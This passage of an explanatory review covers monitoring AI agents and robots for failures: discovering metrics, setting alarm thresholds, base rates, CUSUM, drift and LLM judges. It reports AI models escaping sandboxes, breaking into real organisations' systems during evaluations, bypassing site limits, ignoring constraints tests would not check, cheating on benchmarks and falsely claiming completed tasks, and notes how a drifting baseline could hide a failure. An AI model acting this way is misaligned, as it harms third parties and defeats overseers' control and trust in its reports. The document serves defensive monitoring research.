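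The best coverage ranged from 60% for agents in simulated social situations to 88% for agents browsing the web. It was less than five points lower on comments that the researchers had set aside, so the metrics also applied to comments that had not been used to produce them. Removing the examples of good and bad behaviour lowered coverage by up to 30%.

The measure of redundancy favours metrics that reproduce what people have already noticed, which is a problem for anyone looking for unknown failures. If a metric exposed a failure that every commenter had overlooked, no comment would match its ratings, so the measure would count them as redundant. A team could compensate by reading some of the unmatched ratings before discarding the metrics that produced them.

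Teams can also repeat the process as an agent changes. The model keeps the existing metrics and adds new ones only when new comments require them. When Zhu and colleagues used the metrics to guide changes to an agent's instructions, its performance on text games improved by 20% on average. The metrics therefore seem to capture behaviour that affects success, as well as the commenters' preferences.

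### Sorting robot failures by cause

Robot developers cannot rely on written comments as much, but many robots record video. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) sort recordings of failures into categories that nobody defined beforehand. The moment of failure is already marked in these recordings, so a person or another system has to detect each failure first.

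A program works backwards and forwards through the video from the marked moment, keeping a frame only if it differs enough from the last one kept, which removes long stretches where nothing changes. A model that can interpret images then generates a likely cause from the frames. Another model sorts the causes into categories several times, using differently worded instructions, and merges the results. It sets aside any recording that fits none of the categories, since the recording may show a new type of failure.

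Gupta and colleagues tested the explanations on kitchen robots, for which experts had already recorded the causes of failure. According to an LLM judge, the explanations agreed with the experts in 76% of 100 simulated videos and 57% of 30 real ones. With frames taken at regular intervals, agreement was at most 69% for the simulated videos and 43% for the real ones. The failure categories included failing to grasp or hold objects, choosing the wrong tool or container, and misidentifying what was in the scene.

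A category is most useful for monitoring when it suggests something to measure. A category of dropped objects, for example, suggests monitoring the robot's grip force. When Gupta and colleagues ran a standard topic-finding program on the same explanations, it produced groups that a language model could only describe as "robot planning failures" and "robot task failures", which suggest no metric. Even a clear category may be wrong, because more than four in ten explanations of the real failures did not match the experts' judgments. Someone should watch a few recordings from a category before building a monitor for it.

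### Searching many runs for a violation described in words

A team may know what kind of harm it is worried about but not what form it will take or how many runs it will involve. Suppose someone asks an AI model for a script that encrypts files and, in a separate session, for a web page that demands payment to restore them. Either request could be innocent, but together they suggest ransomware. A judge that reads one transcript at a time cannot connect the two requests.

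*Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, introduces a tool called Meerkat for such cases. A person must first write down the rule the transcripts should obey, for example that nobody can combine the model's answers to do harm. Meerkat groups similar transcripts into clusters, and clusters into larger clusters. An AI agent then explores the clusters, skipping those that look harmless and comparing suspicious transcripts with one another. It returns sets of transcripts that together seem to break the rule. Hodoscope needs no such rule, but a reviewer has to recognise the misbehaviour.

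In the hardest tests, the researchers hid six related transcripts among about 600. They scored the rankings by *average precision*, which is 1 if all the relevant transcripts come first and would be about 0.01 here for a random order. For requests related to biological misuse, a judge that read each transcript separately scored close to 0, while Meerkat scored 0.14 with one model. This is a clear improvement, but a reviewer would still have to read many harmless transcripts.

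Results on a difficult case can also vary between runs. Stein and colleagues ran Meerkat ten times at each of several levels of effort on a case of cyber misuse. Only one of the ten runs at the lowest level ranked the transcripts better than chance, compared with five at the highest level, which used 13 times as much reasoning.

Meerkat's results on real records of AI evaluations are more convincing. The researchers ran it on 364 runs from the top entry on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks. It found that the software around the model had supplied files containing correct answers. When the researchers replaced the results of runs that mentioned these files with those from the next-best entry using the same model, the score fell from 81.8% to 71.7%, and the entry dropped from first place to 14th. On CyBench, a cybersecurity test, Meerkat found cheating in 16 of 464 successful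 runs, about four times as much as earlier audits had estimated.

### From an incident to a monitor

After a real incident, a team can write down what happened, use that description to search its records for other cases, and set up a monitor for future ones. The team may also learn that it was monitoring the wrong unit, such as single actions instead of whole runs.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unwanted behaviour by an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. The behaviour appeared during limited internal use, after the company's evaluations had failed to reveal it. In one test, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system, but the benchmark's instructions said to post them to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model got out of its *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant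 to block outside access, and posted the results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. An evaluation designed for models that stop at obstacles was unlikely to reveal what a more persistent model would do.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new evaluations. Many of its safety controls assessed one action at a time, but a series of acceptable steps could lead to an outcome that nobody would have approved. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that reads the whole run so far and can pause the run and alert the user. Staff also found that the model became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so they trained it to remember them better.

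Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of its unwanted actions, and the company judged all those they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model tried to end every process it was allowed to end on a machine, but the command timed out, so the severity rating seems to depend partly on the outcome as well as on what the model attempted. A replay also tests a monitor mainly on the kinds of failure it was designed around. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored limited access. This is more useful evidence, though it covers a short period.

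### Looking for the same failure in old records

An incident at one company can prompt a search at another. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began looking for similar events in its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access.

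By the next day, staff had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The models were doing exercises in breaking into fictional targets. The test environments should have had no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left them online. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the activity, so waiting for complaints would probably not have revealed it.

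This first review missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic explains that it had relied on an AI agent for the search because there were many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Staff found the missed transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, so the problem was about three months older than it had first appeared.

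Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million internal transcripts, including tests by its red team (which looks for dangerous capabilities), other evaluations, training runs and logs of agents working for other agents. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe.

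Finding the known incidents again was a useful check, although there were only four and staff already knew about them when they designed the search. The review was also limited to what the initial scan picked up, so if a model had done something harmful without leaving a sign of internet access, Claude would never have seen the transcript. Filters like this one take little compute, which makes it practical to search a very large archive for more examples of a known failure, but they are much less suitable for finding new kinds of failure.

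### Revising the description

The description of an incident may need to change as the investigation continues. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, largely because Claude treated the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written. After further experiments, it identified two faults in the models themselves. One was recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions to finish a task. It called the other *biased reasoning*, or interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on.

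Following the new description, staff used a language model to search training records for biased reasoning, which they had not previously tracked closely. The search flagged episodes in which a model recognised a constraint, argued that it did not matter and then acted against it. Between 1.7% and 4.1% of training episodes fit this pattern, depending on the model and the stage of training. These episodes were much milder than the incidents. For example, a model decided that it could ignore an instruction because the automatic tests would not check it.

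A narrower search looked for episodes in which a model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. About 0.025% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos 5, the model in one of the incidents, fitted this description, mostly from a group of tasks that involved using a computer through its screen. In some of these tasks, a fault made the intended solution unavailable, so the model tried various undesirable alternatives.

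This suggests a signal engineers can check before a run begins: whether the task has a legitimate solution. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to confirm this for every cybersecurity challenge, because an agent that cannot complete a task often looks for other ways to do it. Engineers would have had trouble finding this signal in a list of bad actions, since it describes the task rather than the agent.

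Before the incidents, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since built a classifier to detect aggressive attempts to probe or leave a test environment, as well as unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags something, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. But it built them in response to those incidents, so this result does not show how they would handle something new. A test of an older classifier, which checks for dangerous actions in Claude Code, is better evidence about unforeseen failures because Anthropic had not designed the classifier for this kind of incident. It would have stopped the harmful behaviour in two of the first three incidents, but in the other it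 would have blocked only 7% of the model's actions.

The search of 481 million transcripts had ruled out further cases of similar or greater severity, but not milder ones. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described some of these. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around data access restrictions, and got around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and notified each agency involved.

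These cases are so varied that a monitor for break-ins might well miss some of them. Submitting a form, for instance, is usually harmless, and whether it is a failure depends on what the form is for and whether anyone wanted the model to send it. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. While that restriction holds, a model under evaluation should be unable to send such a form to a real website, even if a monitor would have missed the problem.

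## Turning a discovered signal into an alarm

Once a team has found a metric that responds to failures, it must decide how extreme a value should trigger an alarm. If the monitor blocks an action or calls a person, each false alarm interrupts legitimate work.

### Setting a threshold from healthy data

The usual way to set a threshold needs no examples of failure. The team computes the metric on healthy runs that it did not use to build the monitor, then sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of the values exceed it. With 1,000 healthy runs and a target of 1%, the threshold goes between the tenth- and eleventh-highest values.

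The target false alarm rate should depend on how many alarms people can review. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) treat this capacity as fixed and look for the monitor and threshold that detect the most misuse while flagging fewer than 10% of harmless runs. A busy service needs a much lower rate. If it handles a million sessions a day and its staff can review 200, the false alarm rate has to stay near 0.02%.

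Such a strict threshold is hard to set accurately because it depends on the few most extreme healthy values. Suppose a team sets it at the second-highest of 10,000 healthy values. The actual false alarm rate could plausibly be from 0.002% to 0.06%, or about 24 to 560 false alarms a day.

Pramod and colleagues count an alarm as timely only if it comes after an AI agent first commits to something harmful and no later than the action that completes the harm. In one of their examples, an agent commits at message 25 to sending a phishing email and sends the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68, so an alarm at message 71 is too late. When users spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking ones, every monitor they tested was poor at raising the alarm in time, including some that distinguished harmful runs from harmless ones very well.

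### When failures are rare

Suppose ten of the million daily sessions go badly wrong. A monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1% catches nine of them but also flags about 10,000 healthy sessions. Reviewers would have to read about 1,100 flagged sessions for each real failure they found.

The share of alarms that are correct is the monitor's *precision*:

precision = d p / (d p + f (1 − p))

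where d is the detection rate, f is the false alarm rate and p is the share of sessions that fail. Here the precision is 0.09%. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add one correct alarm a day, whereas cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would remove 9,000 false ones. For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to be about nine in a million.

Axelsson (1999) made this argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concluding that the false alarm rate is what limits a detector's performance. A monitor's detection rate no longer matters once people disable or ignore it, and frequent false alarms can lead them to do so, according to *Intrusion Detection*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin.

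Benchmarks can hide this problem because they usually contain many failures. On a test in which half the sessions fail, the monitor above would have 99% precision and an F1 score of 0.94. In the service with ten failures a day, its F1 score would be 0.002. For this reason, Pramod and colleagues report the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate instead of F1.

*HALLMARK* (2026) applies the same calculation to language models that check whether a paper's references are real. If 2% of references are fabricated, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags would be correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash detects fewer fabrications but raises far fewer false alarms, so its precision is 9.3%. These figures imply that the ratio of detection rate to false alarm rate, on which precision depends, is about 2 for GPT-5.1 and 5 for Gemini. The monitor in the example has a ratio of 90, and its reviewers would still be overwhelmed.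 *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict unethical actions, assumes that 8% of cases are unethical. Even at that rate, it reports that no model balances precision and misses well enough for reliable use.

### When there are many metrics

A learned monitor may track hundreds of metrics, and each one adds false alarms. Suppose a team monitors 200 independent metrics, each of which gives a false alarm once in 1,000 hours on average. The chance of no false alarms in a given hour is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%, so there is at least one in about 18% of hours. Across all 200 metrics, the team gets an average of nearly five false alarms a day.

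The *Bonferroni correction* divides the acceptable false alarm rate by the number of metrics. To limit 200 metrics to one false alarm per 1,000 hours overall, the team allows each metric one per 200,000 hours, or about 23 years. The overall limit holds even if the metrics are related.

This correction can cause many more missed failures. If healthy readings follow a normal distribution, the threshold for each metric rises from 3.1 to 4.4 standard deviations above average. Suppose a failure raises one metric by four standard deviations. In any given hour, the reading crosses the lower threshold 82% of the time but the higher one only 34% of the time. If the 200 metrics were really 20 groups of near copies, the team could keep one from each group and bring the detection rate back up to 54%.

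A correction based on the false discovery rate is more lenient when a failure disturbs several metrics at once. The best-known version, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the metrics' p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with q/m, the second with 2q/m, and so on, where m is the number of metrics and q is the acceptable share of false flags. It finds the last p-value within its limit and flags that metric and all those before it.

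With 200 metrics and a q of 10%, the Benjamini–Hochberg limit is 0.0005 for the smallest p-value and 0.0050 for the tenth smallest. Suppose a failure disturbs ten metrics, whose p-values run from 0.0002 to 0.0045, and only two are below 0.0005. A Bonferroni correction at the same 10% flags only those two, while the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure flags all ten.

If the failure affects only one metric, the procedure loses this advantage and would miss the failure as often as Bonferroni's, because both apply the same limit to the smallest p-value. It also raises false alarms on a healthy system. With a q of 10% and independent metrics, it flags at least one metric in 10% of the hours when nothing is wrong. It is therefore more useful for deciding which metrics to examine after an alarm than for deciding when to raise one.

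### Adding up small deviations

CUSUM, the running total in the echo-state monitor for AI agents, detects small, lasting shifts better than a strict threshold on single readings. To watch for a rise, it computes

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

starting from S₀ = 0. Here zₜ is the latest reading, in standard deviations from the healthy average, and k is an allowance for normal variation. The monitor raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a limit h. Healthy readings average 0, so subtracting k keeps pulling the total back towards 0. After a shift larger than k, the total tends to climb. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift that the team wants to detect.

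Suppose a warehouse robot's lifter begins to wear out, and each lift takes slightly longer from the fourth one on. The team uses k = 0.5 and h = 4.77.

| Lift | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, zₜ | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Total, Sₜ | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 5.1 |

No single reading comes close to a typical threshold of three standard deviations, but the total passes its limit on the ninth lift, which is the sixth lift with the fault.

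Engineers usually choose k and h by the *average run length*, which the software company SAS defines as the expected number of samples before an alarm. It should be long in normal operation and short after a shift. According to SigmaXL, another statistical software company, k = 0.5 and h = 4.77 give an average of 370 readings between false alarms when one total is used to detect rises and another to detect falls. These intervals vary widely, with a median of 255 readings.

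If CUSUM and a threshold of three standard deviations on single readings are set to produce false alarms equally often, the single-reading threshold takes an average of 44 readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while CUSUM takes about ten. If the team wants ten times fewer false alarms, the single-reading threshold takes about 240 readings and CUSUM takes between 14 and 15. The time between CUSUM's false alarms grows exponentially with its alarm threshold, h, but its detection delay grows only in proportion to h, so a team can reduce false alarms a great deal for a small increase in delay.

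### A change spread across many signals

When a robot swarm splits in two, each robot's speed may still look normal, but the robots' movements vary together in a different way. *Multi-rank Subspace Change-point Detection with Application in Monitoring Robotic Swarms* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2025) adapts CUSUM to detect such changes. It models healthy data as noise that is equally strong in every direction, and a change as extra variation along a few new directions. The number of new directions is the *rank* of the change.

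Nobody knows the new directions in advance, so the method estimates them from recent data, much as principal component analysis would. It then calculates

Zₜ = Σ (ûᵢ · xₜ)²

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁) + Zₜ − Δ

where xₜ is the list of readings at time t, ûᵢ is the i-th estimated direction and the sum runs over all d estimated directions. Zₜ measures how much of the data lies along those directions. In healthy data it averages dσ², where σ² is the variance of the noise, and Δ is set above that average so that the total tends to fall. The researchers simulated healthy data to find an alarm limit that gave the false alarm rate they wanted.

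The method scores each time step using directions estimated from a window of later steps. This keeps the estimate independent of the data being scored, but delays every alarm by the length of the window. In one simulation with ten signals and a weak change of rank two, the method took 196 steps to raise an alarm. A CUSUM given the exact form of the change took 53, and a chart that evaluated each window separately, without a running total, took 1,226. For a strong change, that chart was faster than the method, at 45 steps compared with 60.

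The method needs the rank, which is usually unknown too. Lee and colleagues ran ten versions in parallel, one for each assumed rank from one to ten, and took the first alarm from any of them. They compared the average delay of this approach with that of a version given the true rank and a version that wrongly assumed a rank of one.

| True rank | Rank known | Ten ranks in parallel | Rank wrongly assumed to be one |
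|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 102 steps | 107 steps | 129 steps |
| 8 | 68 steps | 70 steps | 102 steps |

Not knowing the rank added very little delay when the researchers ran several versions in parallel, each assuming a different rank, while a wrong guess added 27 to 34 steps. The delay would probably have been even smaller with a less strict Bonferroni correction. The researchers set each version to average 50,000 steps between false alarms so that the whole set would average at least 5,000, but this was stricter than necessary because the versions all read the same data and tend to raise false alarms together. When the true rank was three, the parallel set raised an alarm before the change in 185 of 5,000 trials, compared with 429 for the version given the correct rank.

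The version that raises the first alarm also gives an unreliable estimate of the rank. The true rank was the most common estimate, but of the trials that reached the change, only 18% gave the true rank when it was three, and 23% when it was eight.

Lee and colleagues then applied the method to a simulated swarm of 100 agents moving in a circle. They set the alarm limit from a stable period, aiming for one false alarm every 500 seconds. The method raised an alarm at 801.00 seconds, and another running-total method raised one at 801.95. An analysis of the whole recording found a transition around the same time. This agreement suggests the change was real, but they do not give its exact start, so the detection delay is unknown.

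They also analyzed GPS records from four flights by 30 real drones, but did not test an alarm on them. They found the moment in each flight when the running total grew fastest, and compared it with the moment when physical measures such as the swarm's radius and speed changed most. The two moments were 7, 8 and 37 seconds apart in three flights, and 409 seconds apart in the fourth, which had obstacles. Because the fastest growth can only be identified after a flight ends, these results do not show how soon an alarm would have come or how many alarms would have been false.

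### Language models as alarms

LLM judges also have detection rates and false alarm rates, and both vary widely between models. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 3,010 responses, pairing each response that contained misbehaviour with a good one to the same request. Some of the bad responses broke safety rules or exceeded permissions, some followed a misleading hint to a wrong answer, and others exploited loopholes in how a task was judged (*specification gaming*).

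The judges missed from less than 10% to about 70% of the misbehaviour. Judges that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). For four judges, the researchers also compared a plain yes-or-no question with a request for quoted evidence and with a prompt that included labelled examples.

| Judge | Miss rate: plain | Miss rate: evidence | Miss rate: examples | False alarm rate: plain | False alarm rate: evidence | False alarm rate: examples |
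|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 25% | 18% | 32% | 50% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 13% | 22% | 41% | 53% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 7% | 11% | 36% | 58% | 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 20% | 30% | 39% | 36% | 29% |

Asking for evidence made all four judges miss less, but three of them raised many more false alarms. The fourth, Qwen3-14B, raised fewer. Yang and colleagues conclude that prompts mainly exchange one kind of error for the other.

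Even the lowest false alarm rate in the table, 29%, would mean 290,000 false alarms a day in the service with a million sessions. Ordinary sessions would probably cause fewer false alarms, because many of the benchmark's good responses answered requests with a misleading hint that the model resisted, which makes them easy to mistake for bad ones.

Training a judge on known failures can make it worse at finding others. When Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to recognise insecure code, its miss rate for such code fell from 59% to zero, with a false alarm rate of 3%. But its miss rate for specification gaming in code rose from 49% to 86%. The same thing happened with a model twice the size.

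MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses LLM judges to review responses after the fact and direct analysts to possible failures. In everyday use, false alarms were a problem. Over six months, the judges made 2.5 million judgments and reported 140,000 failures, but a second judge confirmed only 6% of them. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes how the team improved 21 judges, each of which checks for one kind of failure. The team chose a suitable model for each judge and rewrote most of the instructions to reserve flags for clear, serious failures. It also ran most judges three to five times on each response and raised a flag only if every run found a failure. The runs stop as soon as one finds no failure, so most responses need little more than one call.

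On 2,482 synthetic test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88 while the number of correct flags rose from 24 to 43, which raised precision from 0.6% to 49%. By the end, fewer than one judgment in 1,000 was a false alarm, but about half the flags were still false because real failures were just as rare.

The judges also caught all 570 severe failures that the team created as a check. These were deliberately unmistakable, though, so the judges may now miss more moderate failures. The team tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases it used to report the improvement, so precision on new cases could be lower.

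Five other judges raised too many alerts to deploy. They checked whether a response followed every instruction in a conversation, and the team had added them to catch new types of failure that the specific judges did not cover. Even their best versions flagged between 2% and 21% of the test cases. Rohlfs and colleagues now think it is more productive to build a separate judge for each of the most important instructions. Their experience suggests that a broad judge for unknown failures will often be too noisy to use as an alarm, though it might still help reviewers choose what to read.

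### Cheap checks before expensive ones

Using a cheap monitor to select cases for a more expensive one can reduce both cost and false alarms. In *StepShield* (2026), simple text-matching rules settle 74.2% of an AI agent's steps and only the rest go to an LLM judge, which cuts the cost of judging by about three quarters. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes earlier work in which a cheap classifier that reads a model's activations screened cases for a language model. The combination performed almost as well as the language model alone and cost little more than the classifier.

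The errors of two stages combine by multiplication:

combined detection rate = d₁ × d₂

combined false alarm rate = f₁ × f₂

where d₂ and f₂ are the second stage's rates on the cases it receives from the first. In the service with a million sessions, the first monitor passes on nine of the ten failures and about 10,000 healthy sessions. If a judge then detects 90% of those failures and flags 5% of those healthy sessions, people receive about eight failures and 500 false alarms a day. Precision rises from 0.09% to 1.6%, and the detection rate falls from 90% to 81%.

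These figures could be too optimistic if the team measured the judge's 5% on ordinary sessions. The first monitor selects sessions that look suspicious, and the judge may find them suspicious for the same reasons. In the worst case, the judge would flag all 10,000. The team should test the judge on sessions the first monitor has selected.

Later stages cannot recover a failure that the first stage discards, a limit that Anthropic's transcript search also had. It can therefore make sense to set the first threshold low and let the judge remove the extra false alarms. If a lower threshold raised the first monitor's detection rate to 99% and its false alarm rate to 5%, the two stages together would detect 89% of failures, but the judge would have to read five times as many sessions and people would receive about 2,500 false alarms a day. Reading a random sample of the discarded sessions would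 hardly help find the missed failures, because even with the original threshold only about one in 990,000 of those sessions is a failure.

Adding judges does not guarantee a lower error rate either. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) tests chains of judges in which each one decides a case if it is confident enough and otherwise passes it on. Each chain was supposed to meet its error target in at least 90% of trials. With confidence thresholds set in a standard way, five chains met the target in only 64% to 76% of trials. Splitting each judge's decision into two separately calibrated steps raised this to between 91% and 95%.

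A small, fast monitor can be more accurate than an LLM judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied customer-service agents that claimed to have completed a task when the database showed otherwise. A small classifier based on word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.83 on new tasks, compared with 0.64 for the best LLM judge, and ran more than 3,000 times faster. The judges tended to accept an agent's claim when the agent sounded confident.

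Advani also reports that when each method flagged 10% of cases, the classifier found 72% of the false claims and the judge only 13%. This comparison exaggerates the classifier's advantage. The published precision figures imply that false claims made up about 7% of the classifier's test cases and 45% of the judge's. If 45% of cases are false claims, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of cases can find only 22% of the false claims.

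The classifier needs labelled examples of the failure. Its AUROC fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. Adding between 50 and 100 examples of each kind from the new domain recovered much of the loss. A team with no labelled examples of the failure yet needs a different first stage, such as a one-class monitor.

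## When normal operation changes

A threshold set on last month's healthy data is useful only while healthy operation still looks the same. When operation drifts, the monitor has to distinguish harmless changes from failures.

### What can change

The *inputs* can change. If a warehouse runs low on stock, healthy robots deliver fewer boxes, and a monitor that tracks deliveries raises false alarms. If stock becomes plentiful, a robot with a slow motor may deliver as many boxes as a healthy robot used to, and the monitor misses the fault.

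The system can also change. A new version of a language model may word its replies differently, and a monitor fitted to the old version may then flag most healthy runs, as Dubey's did after a change of agent model. Wear also changes a system, but wear is a fault the monitor should detect. If a team refits its baseline to robots with worn motors, the monitor will treat slow driving as normal.

People can also change what they count as a failure. Sharp braking is harmless when a warehouse robot carries books, but it matters once the warehouse starts selling glassware. The robot's records look the same as before, so comparing new records with old ones cannot reveal the problem. Anthropic began to track biased reasoning closely only after its incidents, and a baseline built from its earlier training episodes would have included plenty of such reasoning. Conversely, when a team stops caring about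 some behaviour, every alarm about it becomes a false alarm.

Any of these changes can make a good metric useless. Lau (2012), in *Error Detection in Swarm Robotics*, simulated ten robots that collected objects. Healthy robots collected about four every 250 seconds, and a robot with slowed wheels collected one or two. When new objects appeared at a quarter of the usual rate, healthy robots also collected only about one. A threshold set between the two groups no longer separated them, and lowering it would not have helped much, because both healthy and faulty robots often collect nothing when objects are scarce.

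### A baseline that follows the data

An obvious remedy is to let the baseline follow the data. *Exponential averaging* moves it a fixed fraction of the way towards each new reading:

bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + λ (xₜ − bₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the reading at step t, measured in healthy standard deviations, bₜ is the baseline, and λ is the adaptation rate. Suppose λ is 0.05 and the monitor raises an alarm when a reading is more than 3 standard deviations from the previous baseline.

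If the metric drifts by δ at every step, the gap between each reading and the previous baseline follows

eₜ₊₁ = 0.95 eₜ + δ

The gap grows until the 5% of it that the baseline closes at each step equals the drift, δ. It levels off at δ / 0.05, which is below 3 whenever δ is below 0.15. With a drift of 0.14 per step, for example, the gap levels off at 2.8, and the metric can move 14 standard deviations in 100 steps without an alarm.

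| Step | 1 | 10 | 22 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.1 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 7.0 | 14.0 |
| Previous baseline | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 4.4 | 11.2 |
| Gap | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

A frozen baseline would stay at 0 and raise the alarm at step 22.

This calculation leaves out random variation, which would push many readings over the limit once the gap came close to 3 standard deviations. Slower drift can still go unnoticed. If the metric drifts by 0.01 standard deviations per step, the gap levels off at 0.2. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the monitor then raises about 3.6 alarms per 1,000 readings instead of its usual 3.1, even though the metric moves 15 standard deviations in 1,500 steps. Someone could also shift the baseline this way to hide a failure.

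An adaptive baseline also adjusts to sudden faults. If a fault moves the metric by 10 standard deviations and keeps it there, the alarm sounds for 24 steps and then stops, although the fault is still present.

A frozen baseline avoids both problems but cannot adjust to a harmless change. If a new floor surface shifts every robot's speed by 4 standard deviations, a frozen baseline raises an alarm at every reading until someone intervenes, while the adaptive baseline stops after six alarms. Lowering the adaptation rate lets the monitor detect slower drift but prolongs the alarms after a harmless change. At a rate of 0.01, the monitor misses only drift below 0.03 per step, but it raises 29 alarms about the new floor.

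### Asking whether a change does harm

A monitor could avoid this dilemma if it responded only to harmful changes. For a classifier, harm means lower accuracy, but measuring accuracy requires correct answers, or *labels*, which may come late or not at all. If a model predicts whether a hospital patient will die within 14 days, nobody can fully check its predictions until two weeks later.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui et al., 2025) proposes Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M). The method relies on the fact that many different models could have fitted the training data about equally well. When these models agree about new cases, the training data probably determine the answers. If they disagree more than they used to, the training data may not support the deployed model's answers.

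The team first trains the classifier with a final layer that learns a range of plausible scores for each class instead of a single score. The average over this range gives the deployed model's prediction, and random draws from it give alternative predictions.

The team then calibrates the monitor on cases from the original population that it kept out of training. These need no labels. The monitor takes a random batch, draws 5,000 alternative sets of predictions, and calculates for each set

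disagreement = cases where the prediction differs from the deployed model's / all cases in the batch

It records the highest of the 5,000 values, then repeats the process until it has 1,000 of these maximums.

After deployment, the monitor does the same with each batch of new cases. For a target false alarm rate of 10%, it raises an alarm when the highest disagreement falls among the top 10% of the calibration values. Suppose that in 90% of calibration batches of 20 patients, no alternative disagreed with the deployed model about more than five patients. If an alternative disagrees about nine of 20 new patients, the monitor raises an alarm. An influx of patients whose outcomes are easy to predict would change the inputs without increasing disagreement, so it should not trigger an alarm.

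Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised two-class version of the monitor. Among all models with low error on the training data, it finds the one that disagrees most with the deployed model, instead of drawing alternatives at random. If no such model disagrees more on the new data than on the old, the false alarm rate is at most the chosen level plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. If the highest disagreement rises, the monitor detects the shift with high probability given enough data, and more harmful shifts take fewer new cases to detect. But a harmful shift may not raise the highest disagreement, especially if the deployed model was already poor. The detection rate is then only of the same order as the false alarm rate, however many cases the monitor checks.

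The false alarm guarantee also does not cover shifts that make the alternative models disagree with one another while the deployed model remains accurate. The proofs show that if accuracy falls, some low-error model must disagree more on the new data. The converse, that more disagreement means lower accuracy, requires disagreement to rise by at least twice the *total variation distance* between the old and new inputs. This distance is the largest difference between any one event's probabilities in the two populations. Disagreement between two models is such an event, so its probability cannot rise by more than this distance, and no real shift can meet the condition.

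All the guarantees assume that the correct answer for a given input stays the same. If a new treatment saves patients who would previously have died, the same kinds of patients arrive and the alternatives disagree no more than before, but the model's predictions are wrong more often.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets with shifts known to reduce accuracy. The table gives detection rates for different batch sizes at a target false alarm rate of 10%.

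| Shift | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases | 100 cases | 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease patients at other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% |
| Newly collected photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% | 91% | 99% |
| Tissue images from another hospital | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

D3M is reliable with 200 cases but erratic with small batches. For heart disease with 50 cases, the standard deviation between runs was 33 percentage points. An earlier method, Detectron, had a higher detection rate in six of the nine comparisons with up to 50 cases, but it needs the training data and further training during deployment. D3M needs neither, which matters when the training data are private medical records.

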